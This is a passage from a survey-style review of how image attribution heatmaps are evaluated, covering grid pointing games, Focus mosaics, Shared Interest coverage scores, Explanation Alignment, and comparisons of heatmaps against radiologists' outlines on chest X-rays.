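*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the evaluation to LRP, which also scored almost perfectly on DiFull. Unlike the gradient, LRP is not guaranteed to do so. To show this, Rao and colleagues inserted a layer with two extra units into the network. One unit adds up the activity of the disconnected tiles, and the other carries the same sum with the opposite sign. The two cancel, so the class scores don't change. But the LRP rule they used follows only positive contributions, so it ignores the negative unit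 and sends nearly all of the relevance to tiles that cannot affect the output. Two networks that produce identical outputs for every image can therefore get very different LRP heatmaps.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of a network after the last convolutional layer. It takes that layer's features as given and estimates which of them matter to the class score. Integrated Gradients normally traces the score back to the pixels, which is harder. Most comparisons of the two therefore mix the effect of the method with the effect of the layer.

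To separate them, Rao and colleagues ran every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. For each of the two later layers, they treated the network before that layer as preprocessing and enlarged the heatmap to the size of the grid. They used two-by-two grids and 2,000 heatmaps per method.

On the grid pointing game, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input scored close to the chance level of 0.25 when applied at the input, but about as well as Grad-CAM when applied at the last layer. When Grad-CAM was applied at the input, its median score fell below chance. Nearly all of the apparent gap between these methods therefore came from the layer at which they were applied. The pattern held on all seven convolutional networks in the extended study. *Playing the Network Backward* found a similar result, with several leading methods scoring about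 the same once their heatmaps had the same resolution.

At the last layer, RISE still placed its values poorly on about half of the grids. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation also stayed weak. On most of the networks, they could not do better than chance at that layer, because the averaging step after it gives every position the same gradient.

LRP scored well at every layer, but only with suitable settings. At the input, it did poorly when γ, the extra weight for positive contributions, was 0.01 or below, but well when γ was 0.25, a common choice. Rao and colleagues think that suppressing negative contributions simply preserves the last layer's pattern down to the pixels. If so, LRP's high scores at the input partly reflect its results at the last layer, and its heatmaps leave out some of the network's computation.

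In newer work, the best-scoring method still depends on the layer. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), LRP had the best grid scores at the input and Grad-CAM had the best at the last layer, except on the transformer ViT-B/16.

The scoring rule also matters. *Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) used 25 grids and counted a success when most of the 15,000 highest values lay in the correct tile. Integrated Gradients succeeded in 66% of cases and the paper's own variant of it in 83%. These are success rates, not shares of positive value. The paper also used a different network, but the highest values may fall in the correct tile much more often than the many small ones, which the usual score also includes.

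### What smoothing did for Integrated Gradients

Rao and colleagues found that blurring the finished heatmap was enough to raise the input-layer score of Integrated Gradients. On the network VGG11, the widest blur raised that score above Grad-CAM's last-layer score.

Blurring helps partly because the grid score discards negative values. If the dog tile contains the neighbouring values +5 and −3, and another tile contains +4 and −4, the positive values alone give the dog tile a score of 5/9 = 0.56. Blurring mixes neighbouring values before the negative ones are discarded. This leaves the net totals already present in the speckled heatmap, +2 for the dog tile and 0 for the other, so the score rises to 1.

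Blurring also made Integrated Gradients score high and low on the same grids as Grad-CAM. The table gives the rank correlation between the two methods' grid scores for different widths of the blurring filter, in pixels, with Grad-CAM applied at the last layer and Integrated Gradients at the input.

| Network | No blur | 33 | 129 | 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
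| ResNet-18 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Agreement with Grad-CAM is not evidence of faithfulness. The useful blurs are also wide. The 129-pixel filter has a standard deviation of 32 pixels, the width of one cell in a ResNet's final grid. It effectively removes the fine detail that is the main reason for computing a heatmap at the input. It also spreads some attribution across tile borders, which slightly lowers the DiFull score.

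Blurring doesn't work for every method and network. For the gradient multiplied by the input, it raised the correlation from 0.27 to as much as 0.49 on VGG11, but only from 0.14 to 0.18 on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, a step in ResNets that shifts the network's internal signals to centre on zero. The sign of a signal then no longer shows whether it counts for or against the class, so adding up neighbouring values stops being informative. They tested this on a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, and blurring gave no systematic improvement there either.

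### Typical and extreme heatmaps

Papers usually illustrate a method with a few heatmaps, and the choice of examples can make almost any method look good. RISE, for example, places its values well on about half of the grids and poorly on the rest, and an average score also hides this split.

Grids make a fairer display possible because the correct tile can always be in the same place. Rao and colleagues sorted all the heatmaps for the top-left tile by score and divided them into six groups: the best 2%, the next 3%, two groups of 45% each, then 3% and the worst 2%. They averaged each group into one picture and called the procedure AggAtt. The end groups are small because most methods behaved consistently over the middle range and differed mainly in their best and worst cases.

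In their worst cases on the ordinary grid test, Grad-CAM and the gradient multiplied by the input often went wrong by highlighting something in another tile that resembled the target class. The network may really have used it, as with the husky and the wolf. In the worst cases on DiFull, the network could not have used the other tiles, because they are disconnected.

### Mosaics with two target tiles

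Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) developed a similar test in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*. Their mosaics have four tiles in random positions, two from the target class and two from other classes. The Focus score is the share of the explanation's positive value that falls on the two target tiles, so the score expected by chance is 0.5. The table shows some of their results and each network's accuracy on ordinary images.

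| Data and network | Accuracy | Grad-CAM | LRP | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and cats, VGG16 | 99% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Indoor scenes, VGG16 | 69% | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 36% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 64% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 61% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

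Arias-Duart and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM and LRP are reliable and that Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are almost random. But they ran Grad-CAM at the last layer and Integrated Gradients at the input. Given what Rao and colleagues found, the table is better evidence about these methods as people usually run them than about the methods themselves. The table's version of LRP also follows only positive contributions in the convolutional layers, which favours it on this kind of score.

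The score depends on the model. When Arias-Duart and colleagues replaced a trained network with a random one, Grad-CAM's Focus for cats fell from 0.94 to 0.49. Randomising only the top layer also brought it down to chance. Scores tended to be higher when the two cat tiles were next to each other, probably in part because value that spilled over a border could then land on another cat.

They also use low scores to look for flaws in the classifier. In one mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, Grad-CAM's heatmap for "peacock" scored only 0.49, and some of its value lay on the round scale on an iguana's cheek, which resembles the eyespot on a peacock's feather. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on the heatmap being right and the model being wrong, whereas the comparison of methods relies on the opposite. As with the train and its tracks, one cannot tell from the score alone whether the heatmap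 or the model is wrong.

### Counting negative values

Focus ignores negative values. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, included them. They treat positive value on the target tiles as true positives and on the other tiles as false positives. Negative value counts as a false negative on the target tiles and as a true negative elsewhere. This fills a complete confusion matrix, the table that researchers use to count a classifier's correct and incorrect answers, and yields the usual measures. Precision is the same as Focus. Specificity is the share of all value on the other tiles that is negative. Two invented heatmaps show how far they can diverge:

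| | Target tiles, positive | Target tiles, negative | Other tiles, positive | Other tiles, negative | Precision | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap A | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Heatmap B | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Heatmap B resembles what Fresz and colleagues found for B-cos networks, which generate their own heatmaps. Those heatmaps had high precision but near-zero specificity because they contained almost no negative values. On ImageNet mosaics with ResNet-50, no method's average specificity reached 0.6, and none did well on every measure.

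Fresz and colleagues regard low specificity as a failure, which is debatable. A car may be irrelevant to the score for "cat" without counting against it, and a faithful heatmap would then give the car no value. Specificity is undefined if a heatmap has only zeros on the other tiles, and adding even a small positive value there makes it zero. Precision also has a flaw, as they point out, because a heatmap that highlights only a single pixel in the right tile gets a perfect score.

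They also tested whether the methods rank in the same order on individual mosaics, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rankings. For precision on ImageNet, the statistic was 0.71 with ResNet-50 and 0.56 with VGG11. The order also changed between networks. LIME had the best average precision on ResNet-50 but the fifth best on VGG11.

When the mosaics contained two similar breeds of mountain dog, the agreement fell to 0.25 and 0.14. Precision was low, and for some methods it rose and fell together from one mosaic to the next. With cats and sports cars, the methods mostly did poorly on different mosaics. The shared failures on the dogs probably come from the classifier, which finds evidence for one breed in photographs of the other.

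### Are grids too unlike the training images?

Arias-Duart and colleagues argue that mosaics largely avoid the main objection to deletion tests, because every tile is an intact photograph and only the borders are unusual. That is true for the early layers, which process small areas. But the classifier as a whole receives an image with up to four subjects and four times as many pixels as its training images.

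The accuracy figures from Fresz and colleagues suggest that this matters. On ImageNet mosaics, where the target class fills two of the four tiles, ResNet-50 ranked that class first 63% of the time and VGG11 only 35%. On the mosaics of cats and sports cars, ResNet-50 ranked "tabby" first in 27% of cases and "sports car" first in 17.5%. It ranked another class first more than half of the time, although "tabby" and "sports car" were each in its top five about three times in four. Some of these other classes may have been closely related, such as another kind of cat. Even so, many of the heatmaps explain a class that the network did not rank first.

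Rao and colleagues use only confidently classified photographs, which makes it more likely that every tile contains clear evidence. Their results therefore describe easy photographs, and a method could do worse on the ambiguous ones that people most want explained.

DiFull avoids most of the problem by passing each tile through the convolutional layers alone and at its normal size. But this requires rewiring the classifier, so the network being explained is not quite the one people use. In the ordinary grid test, if the network averages over positions, one can compare the grid's score for "dog" with the average of the four tiles' separate scores. If the two are close, the grid has not disturbed the network much, and a misplaced heatmap is less likely to be caused by the unusual picture.

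## Shared Interest: comparing heatmaps with human annotations

The tests with pasted objects, rendered scenes and grids use what experimenters know about a model to judge its heatmaps. In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022) instead take the heatmaps as given and use them to judge the model.

An analyst who wants to know what a classifier generally relies on can inspect only a few heatmaps by eye, and often picks the ones that look interesting. Boggust and colleagues instead score every heatmap against the image regions that people annotated. The analyst can then sort a whole dataset by score and find the images where the model seems to rely on different regions.

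### Three scores for two sets of pixels

The scores compare two sets of pixels. G is the annotated reference, and S, the salient set, contains the pixels that the heatmap marks as important. With |G| for the number of pixels in G, G ∩ S for the pixels in both sets and G ∪ S for the pixels in at least one of them, the scores are:

IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|

saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

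Ground truth coverage is the share of the annotated region that the heatmap highlights. Saliency coverage is the share of the highlighted pixels that lie inside that region. They correspond to recall and precision, respectively.

Suppose an object covers 40 pixels of a 100-pixel image, and a heatmap marks 20 pixels, 16 of them on the object. Together, the object and the marked pixels cover 40 + 20 − 16 = 44 pixels, so the IoU is 16/44 ≈ 0.36. The table compares this heatmap with some extreme ones.

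| Salient set | IoU | Ground truth coverage | Saliency coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels, 16 on the object | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 pixel, on the object | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1.00 |
| The whole image | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 20 random pixels, 8 on the object | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A heatmap that marks a single pixel on the object gets perfect saliency coverage, and one that marks the whole image gets perfect ground truth coverage, so neither score means much without the other. IoU penalises both extremes, but it penalises the single pixel more. Marking the whole image scores 0.40, which is higher than the score of the heatmap with four fifths of its pixels on the object.

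The three scores satisfy 1/IoU = 1/(ground truth coverage) + 1/(saliency coverage) − 1, so IoU can never exceed the lower of the other two.

Saliency coverage is the mass score with every marked pixel counted equally, and it has several names. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, list it as the "hard" form of the energy-based pointing game. *The privacy-explainability trade-off* calls it "ground truth concordance" (GTC), but Boggust and colleagues use GTC for a different measure, ground truth coverage. The heatmap in the example has a GTC of 0.80 under one definition and 0.40 under the other.

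### From a heatmap to a set

A heatmap gives each pixel a number, so someone has to choose a threshold above which a pixel joins S. For the plain gradient, Boggust and colleagues take absolute values and keep the pixels more than one standard deviation above the heatmap's mean.

For example, a heatmap might have ten pixels with the values 9, 6, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation 2.9, so the cut-off is 4.9 and S contains the pixels with 9 and 6. If the strongest pixel had the value 30 instead of 9, the cut-off would rise to 12.9 and the pixel with 6 would drop out of S, although its value had not changed.

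LIME scores image patches, and Shared Interest keeps the five with the largest positive effect on the prediction. For text reviews, it adds words, starting with the most important, until the model makes its original prediction with 85% confidence from those words alone. One could do the same with image patches, but the classifier would then have to judge mostly blank pictures, which is the weakness of deletion tests.

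Boggust and colleagues describe Shared Interest as robust to this choice in their main text. Their evidence is that they used one kind of rule for images and another for text, and found informative cases with both. But they never applied both kinds of rule to the same image, so this can't show how changing the rule affects an image's scores.

The appendix to Shared Interest reports tests of different rules for choosing which pixels count as salient, using ImageNet photographs of vehicles. The rules were cut-offs at the mean and at one and two standard deviations above it, fixed shares of the pixels from 5% to 75%, and sets as large as the annotated region. Stricter cut-offs raised saliency coverage and lowered the other two scores. Boggust and colleagues therefore advise comparing scores only within one attribution method and one rule, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's use of "robust".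 The claim holds in a weaker sense, because the paper defines eight patterns of model behaviour and examples of all eight appeared with each of the six attribution methods in the appendix. An image may still move from one pattern to another when the rule changes.

Keeping a fixed share of the pixels can limit ground truth coverage however good the heatmap is. If S is always 5% of the image and the annotated region fills 60%, coverage cannot exceed 5/60 ≈ 0.08. Boggust and colleagues consider such rules safe only when the annotated regions are all of similar size. If S has exactly as many pixels as G, both coverages equal the relevance rank accuracy in CLEVR-XAI.

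### Eight patterns

Boggust and colleagues found eight recurring patterns by sorting and examining images and reviews. They define each pattern by the scores and whether the prediction was correct. The examples below come from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with LIME heatmaps and boxes as the annotated references.

| Pattern | Prediction | Scores | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | correct | high IoU | Trailer truck: S fills nearly the whole box |
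| Sufficient subset | correct | high saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Tractor: S covers mainly a tyre |
| Sufficient context | correct | low IoU | Snowmobile: S covers a helmet |
| Context dependent | correct | high ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Streetcar: S covers the streetcar and the tracks |
| Confuser | wrong | high IoU | Moped, predicted as "motor scooter" |
| Insufficient subset | wrong | high saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Shopping cart, predicted as "whippet": S covers the faces of two dogs in the cart |
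| Distractor | wrong | low IoU | Moped, predicted as "church": S covers a church in the background |
| Context confusion | wrong | high ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Trailer truck, predicted as "harvester": S also covers the field beside it |

Some of these wrong predictions come from problems with ImageNet's labels. The dataset has separate labels for mopeds and motor scooters, which even people find difficult to tell apart, and it allows only one label for a picture that contains both a moped and a church.

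"High" and "low" have no fixed values, because the right boundaries depend on the attribution method and on the rule for building S. The definitions also overlap. An image with low ground truth coverage also has a low IoU, so every "sufficient subset" meets the definition of "sufficient context" as well. Counting the patterns therefore requires an extra rule for which one takes precedence.

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) set numerical boundaries for the two coverages to pick heatmaps for a user study. Values up to 0.25 were low, from 0.35 to 0.65 medium and from 0.75 high, and values in between were left out. The heatmap from the example, with 0.80 and 0.40, fits none of the study's groups. These boundaries suited a study that needed clear cases, but an analyst who used them to sort a whole dataset would leave many images unclassified.

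The scores don't establish everything that the pattern names imply. "Sufficient" suggests that the tyre alone was enough for the model to recognise a tractor, but LIME doesn't test this. Testing it would require showing the model only the tyre. The rule for text does include such a test, since the model has to reach its prediction from the selected words.

Boxes also make the patterns harder to interpret, because they contain background. Nishankar and colleagues measured that ImageNet objects fill 18% of the picture on average, and their boxes 59%. At those proportions, a heatmap that matched the object's outline exactly would have a ground truth coverage of only 18/59 = 0.31 against the box. An analyst might then classify it as "sufficient subset" and wrongly conclude that the model had used only part of the object.

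Boggust and colleagues also found a real case of the train and its tracks. The model correctly recognised an electric locomotive, LIME marked the tracks around it, and the scores were low. They take this as a sign that the tracks mattered to the model, but the scores would be the same if the heatmap were wrong and the model had not relied on the tracks.

### A dermatologist and a machine learning researcher

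To see whether the patterns help people in practice, Boggust and colleagues explored them with two users. The first, a dermatologist, spent 30 minutes with a classifier that labelled photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 0.822. The annotated references were outlines of the lesions, and S was again LIME's top five patches.

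The "human aligned" images gave the dermatologist some confidence in the model. The dermatologist found the "context dependent" images, where S included skin around the lesion, interesting because cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible edge and the model might be picking up changes that people miss. After seeing the many "sufficient context" and "distractor" images, where S covered distant skin or artefacts in the photograph, the dermatologist no longer trusted the model and said, "I would discard the model."

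The artefacts are the most convincing evidence here. They occur only in the dataset's benign photographs, which anyone can check without a heatmap, so they would help a classifier identify benign lesions. The "context dependent" images are weaker evidence. S always contains five patches, so if a lesion is small, S may cover all of it and much of the surrounding skin, regardless of what the model used. The pattern that impressed the dermatologist may therefore be a by-product of always selecting five patches.

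The second user helped develop Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), a method that looks for a minimal set of features from which the model can still make its prediction. This session lasted 45 minutes and used a model that predicted from beer reviews how the reviewer had rated the beer's appearance. Annotators had marked the sentences about appearance. This researcher had previously analysed the same data by skimming a long unsorted file.

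By sorting the reviews, the researcher found things they had missed when skimming. Some correct predictions depended only on the word "beautiful", which is positive but could refer to any aspect of a beer, so the model had probably learnt to recognise general praise. In some "sufficient context" reviews, the words that SIS selected lay outside the marked sentences because the annotators had marked the wrong passage or too little. The researcher had never noticed an annotation error in this dataset before.

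The researcher also saw that most reviews had high saliency coverage and took this as a sign that SIS was working. So within 45 minutes, the researcher had used the same scores to judge the model, the annotations and the attribution method. Judging any one of these from the scores is reasonable if the other two can be trusted. The researcher knew the data well enough to decide case by case, which would not have been possible with only an average score.

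In both sessions, the scores led people to images worth examining. Nobody did the same task without the scores, so the sessions don't show how much better this is than browsing at random. The researcher's comparison with earlier work came from memory.

### Asking which predictions match a region

Boggust and colleagues also let users draw the reference themselves by marking any region of a photograph. The software then computes a gradient heatmap for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, turns each heatmap into a set, and lists the classes whose sets agree best with the marked region.

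Shared Interest demonstrates this on a photograph of a person with an otterhound. Marking the dog's face and body returned three dog breeds as the top classes, though none was "otterhound". Marking only the head or only the snout still returned dog breeds. The person's hat returned "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet", and a piece of stone wall returned classes such as "cliff". ImageNet has no class for hands, and marking a hand returned "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar", objects that people often hold or touch in photographs.

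These results are suggestive, since a wrong heatmap method is unlikely to produce three kinds of hat by luck. However, the list ranks classes by where their heatmaps lie, not by how strongly the model predicts them, so a class with a negligible score can come first. Showing each class's score next to its overlap would help. There is also always a top three, even for a region that doesn't affect the model's predictions, so it would help to mark a few arbitrary regions for comparison.

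### Averaging the scores to compare models

*Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2024), a later paper from Boggust's group, averages the IoU and the pointing-game hits over a dataset to score a whole model. It reports the two averages next to the model's accuracy and presents the result as a measure of how often the model decides for the right reasons.

In their first experiment, they constructed the reference by adding a coloured square of 5 by 5 pixels to the corner of each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained one network on images where the square's colour revealed the digit, and another on images where the colour was random. They computed gradient heatmaps with the cut-off at one standard deviation above the mean.

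| Training colours | Accuracy, colour reveals digit | Accuracy, random colours | Peak on digit | IoU with digit | Peak on square | IoU with square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% | 0.294 | 0.0% | 0.001 |
| Revealing | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.087 | 93.7% | 0.222 |

The second network's accuracy falls by more than half when the colours become random, so it relied on the square, and the heatmaps show this. The experiment therefore also supports the gradient as an attribution method for these networks. It also shows that an IoU means little on its own. The first network could use only the digit, yet its average IoU is only 0.294. The square has 25 pixels, so a salient set that contained the whole square and 75 other pixels would have an IoU of 0.25.

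In a second experiment, Bang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In one training set, black hair went with smiling and blond hair with not smiling. The resulting classifier was 93.6% accurate on test images with a similar bias, slightly better than one trained on balanced data. On balanced images, it was 66.2% accurate. The peak of its Grad-CAM heatmap never fell on the mouth, while the peak for the classifier trained on balanced data fell there in 26.3% of images.

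A hit rate of 26.3% would normally count as poor, but Bang and colleagues attribute it to the reference region, which leaves out the cheeks and eyes even though they also reveal a smile. That explanation is reasonable, but it weakens their claim that the score exposes bias without anyone having to guess what the bias is. A score of zero is a sign that something is wrong, but one still has to look at the heatmaps or test the model on balanced images to learn that the cause was hair colour.

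They then trained three classifiers in the same way on the balanced data and compared the heatmaps with several parts of the face.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Peak on mouth | Peak on nose | IoU with mouth | IoU with nose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Bang and colleagues conclude that the classifiers use different features, and suggest choosing one that doesn't depend on the mouth if people are likely to wear masks. This time there is no separate evidence of which features the models use. The mouth and the nose are close together, and Grad-CAM's grid on a ResNet-50 is coarse, so a shift by one cell might move the heatmap's peak from one to the other. Covering the mouths in the test images would easily have shown whether each classifier depends on the mouth, and I expect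 anyone choosing a classifier for masked faces to do this anyway.

Finally, they scored 195 ImageNet models against the dataset's boxes. Models with nearly the same accuracy could have very different scores. ConvNeXt Tiny and a RegNet model both classified 81% to 82% of images correctly, but their average IoUs were 0.35 and 0.57, respectively. The two ways of scoring ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Neither predicted how well a model's features transferred to another dataset when the researchers gave the model one example per class.

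IoU depended heavily on the attribution method, ranging from 0 to 0.2 with the gradient and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, which Bang and colleagues explain by the blocky gradient heatmaps that transformers produce. They therefore warn against comparing scores across attribution methods or across these two types of model. Averaging over many images evens out occasional errors in the heatmaps, as they hope, but it doesn't remove errors that an attribution method makes on every image.

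### Scores without a cut-off

Several papers have tried to avoid choosing a cut-off or to reduce its effect. *The privacy-explainability trade-off* repeats its calculation at ten evenly spaced thresholds. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) measures precision with the mass score, which doesn't require selecting a set of pixels. Its recall measure does require one, so it keeps the pixels that hold 75% of the heatmap's total value.

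IoU also has continuous versions. Karagoz and colleagues compare the heatmap's value at each pixel with the reference's value, which is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, then divide the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. This score depends on the heatmap's scale. If a heatmap has the value 0.5 on each of an object's four pixels and 0 elsewhere, it highlights exactly the right pixels but scores only 2/4 = 0.5. *Attention IoU* (2025), which looks for biases in classifiers trained on CelebA, first divides each map by its total, so only the relative values affect the score. It can also compare two heatmaps directly, whereas ordinary IoU would need a cut-off for each.

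*Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) replaces ground truth coverage with a more lenient score, the share of annotated boxes in which the heatmap highlights any relevant part. If a scan has four boxes and the heatmap highlights part of three, the score is 0.75, even if it marks only a few pixels in each. This makes sense when a finding can be recognised from a small part of it. The paper combines the score with two kinds of precision, since a heatmap that marked the whole scan would cover every box.

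### Using the scores to rank attribution methods

Other researchers use IoU to compare attribution methods instead of models. *Saliency-Bench*, for example, uses a threshold to turn heatmaps into sets of pixels, then evaluates the methods by their average IoU with human annotations, alongside tests of faithfulness. Boggust and colleagues use the same formula in Shared Interest, but they assume that the heatmap is right in order to learn about the model. Ranking attribution methods this way requires assuming instead that the model relied on the annotated region.

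Shared Interest treats LIME's low score on the electric locomotive as a finding about the classifier, but a ranking of explanation methods would count the same score against LIME, even if the classifier did use the tracks. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, who include IoU in their own comparison, acknowledge this problem.

Training can also change the scores. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) fine-tunes models so that their heatmaps either agree with human masks or fall outside them, while limiting the change in the models' performance. A score therefore reflects both the model and the attribution method, and a high score may be due to either.

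Ranking attribution methods is defensible when separate evidence shows that the model relies on the region. For the network trained on revealing colours, the loss of accuracy shows that it used the square, so a low score would be justified for a method that missed the square. For ordinary photographs, one could keep only the images on which removing the object sharply lowers the class score. Whether a heatmap is solid or scattered would still affect its score, however. Boggust and colleagues observed that methods which mark continuous regions, such as Grad-CAM, often score higher than those which mark scattered pixels, and therefore advised against comparing scores between methods at all. A fair ranking would at least have to bring the heatmaps to the same resolution and make the salient sets the same size.

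A ranking by agreement with people can also be useful in itself. If someone wants heatmaps to locate objects, it doesn't matter what the classifier relied on. Zhou and colleagues note that if two explanations for human readers are equally correct, the one closer to human expectations may be preferable because it is easier to understand. Agreement can then decide between them, but a different test has to establish that they are equally correct.

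Even for this purpose, IoU is an imperfect measure, because it can be the same for heatmaps that people judge differently. If an object covers 40 pixels, a salient set of 160 pixels that contains the whole object has an IoU of 0.25, and so does a set of 10 pixels inside the object. Zhao and colleagues showed 90 participants Grad-CAM heatmaps, each drawn in nine versions with different display settings, and asked them to select the versions that captured the object. Participants selected 3.6 versions on average when the heatmap extended beyond the object and 2.4 when it covered only part of it. As IoU rose, approval also grew almost twice as fast for colour heatmaps and contour lines as for plain masks, which show only the salient set.

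Boggust and colleagues suggest another way to test attribution methods with their scores. One could repeat Adebayo and colleagues' test with randomised weights, but measure the change in the two coverages instead of in single pixels. That would show whether the heatmap had moved off the object or only become noisier. This test doesn't require the model to rely on the annotated region, because the known change is in the network and the region is only a reference point. *Saliency Cards* (2022), a later paper by Boggust and others, describes each method by ten attributes instead of ranking methods by a single score. It separates a method's sensitivity to changes in the model or data from how people perceive the result.

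## Medical images: heatmaps against experts' outlines

A doctor could use a heatmap to find the disease that a classifier reports, or to check whether the classifier based its report on the disease. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes the second use, in which a physician checks whether the highlighted areas are medically relevant. Researchers usually test both uses the same way, by comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines.

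These outlines are less certain than the outline of a train. Radiologists must judge where fluid in a lung begins and ends, and two careful radiologists may draw it differently. A heatmap's score is therefore hard to interpret without a human score for comparison.

### Five radiologists and ten findings

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, provided such a human score for ten findings on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. The findings include fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart, lung lesions, and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Two radiologists outlined each finding on the test images to create the annotated reference. Three others outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. All five knew from the dataset's labels which findings were present, so they only had to locate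 them.

The researchers scored the three radiologists' outlines against the reference the same way they scored the heatmaps. The human score therefore measures agreement between two groups, and a heatmap can exceed it.

The researchers tested seven attribution methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, LRP, occlusion, DeepLIFT and Eigen-CAM. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. Eigen-CAM shows the strongest pattern in the network's last grids and doesn't use the class score. The heatmaps came from ensembles of 30 networks trained only on whole-image labels. To compute IoU, they cut each heatmap at the threshold that best separated its high values from its low ones. For the pointing game, which they call hit rate, they used the heatmap's highest pixel and the point the radiologists had marked.

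Grad-CAM on the network DenseNet121 generally did best, so they compared it with the radiologists, using only X-rays on which the classifier had detected the finding. The table summarises the results from the July 2022 version of their paper.

| | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists significantly better | 5 findings | 7 findings |
| No significant difference | 3 findings | 3 findings |
| Grad-CAM significantly better | 2 findings | none |
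| Grad-CAM's average shortfall | about a quarter | 29% |
| Largest shortfall (lung lesions) | 76% | 66% |

Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and on consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), where its IoU was 56% higher. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, found that the three radiologists drew tighter outlines than the two who made the reference, although both groups had the same instructions. The three radiologists' outlines typically had only 68% of the reference's area, so the IoU of such an outline could not exceed 0.68 even if it lay entirely inside the reference. Grad-CAM may have scored higher simply because its broad blobs match the reference's looser outlines better. Hit rate is probably the fairer comparison, because the point a radiologist marks doesn't depend on how tightly they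 draw.

### Small lesions, thin tubes and unsure classifiers

The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared several times on the same X-ray. For example, the classifier detected support devices very well, with an AUROC of 0.969. (This is the chance that it scores a random X-ray with the finding above a random one without it.) But the heatmaps' average IoU for these devices was 0.163, and their hit rate was 0.357. Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to trace a thin tube. The classifier may also need only part of a device to recognise it, in which case even a faithful heatmap would have a low IoU.

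Grad-CAM also located findings better when the classifier was more confident. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, describe a property of such networks that may partly explain this. In a DenseNet, a class activation map M, from which Grad-CAM keeps the positive values, satisfies

sum of all values of M = H × W × (z − b)

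where H and W are the height and width of the grid, z is the class score and b is a constant. A low class score leaves little positive evidence in the map, so the highest value may be little more than noise. If so, heatmaps are least useful for locating a finding when the classifier is unsure.

The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of model. On the Stanford X-rays, Chapagai and colleagues compared hit rates on the findings a classifier had reported with hit rates on all the outlined findings. Their DenseNet's hit rate was higher on the reported findings (0.687 against 0.541), but their vision transformer's was lower (0.151 against 0.368).

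### Moving the box

Hearts are in roughly the same place on every chest X-ray, so a heatmap can score well on an enlarged heart without showing anything specific to the patient. To measure this, Qiu draws a box around the heatmap's largest highlighted region and moves copies of the box to other places, including the centre of the image. For a given finding, the heatmap passes if the original box overlaps the reference significantly more often than the best of the moved copies does.

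On the Stanford X-rays, class activation maps and Grad-CAM passed the test for only two or three of the eight to ten findings where it was informative. Grad-CAM's own boxes met a lenient criterion slightly less often on average than moved copies of them did (59.8% against 60.6%). In a second collection, ChestX-ray14, a moved copy of the class activation map's box met this criterion for every enlarged heart.

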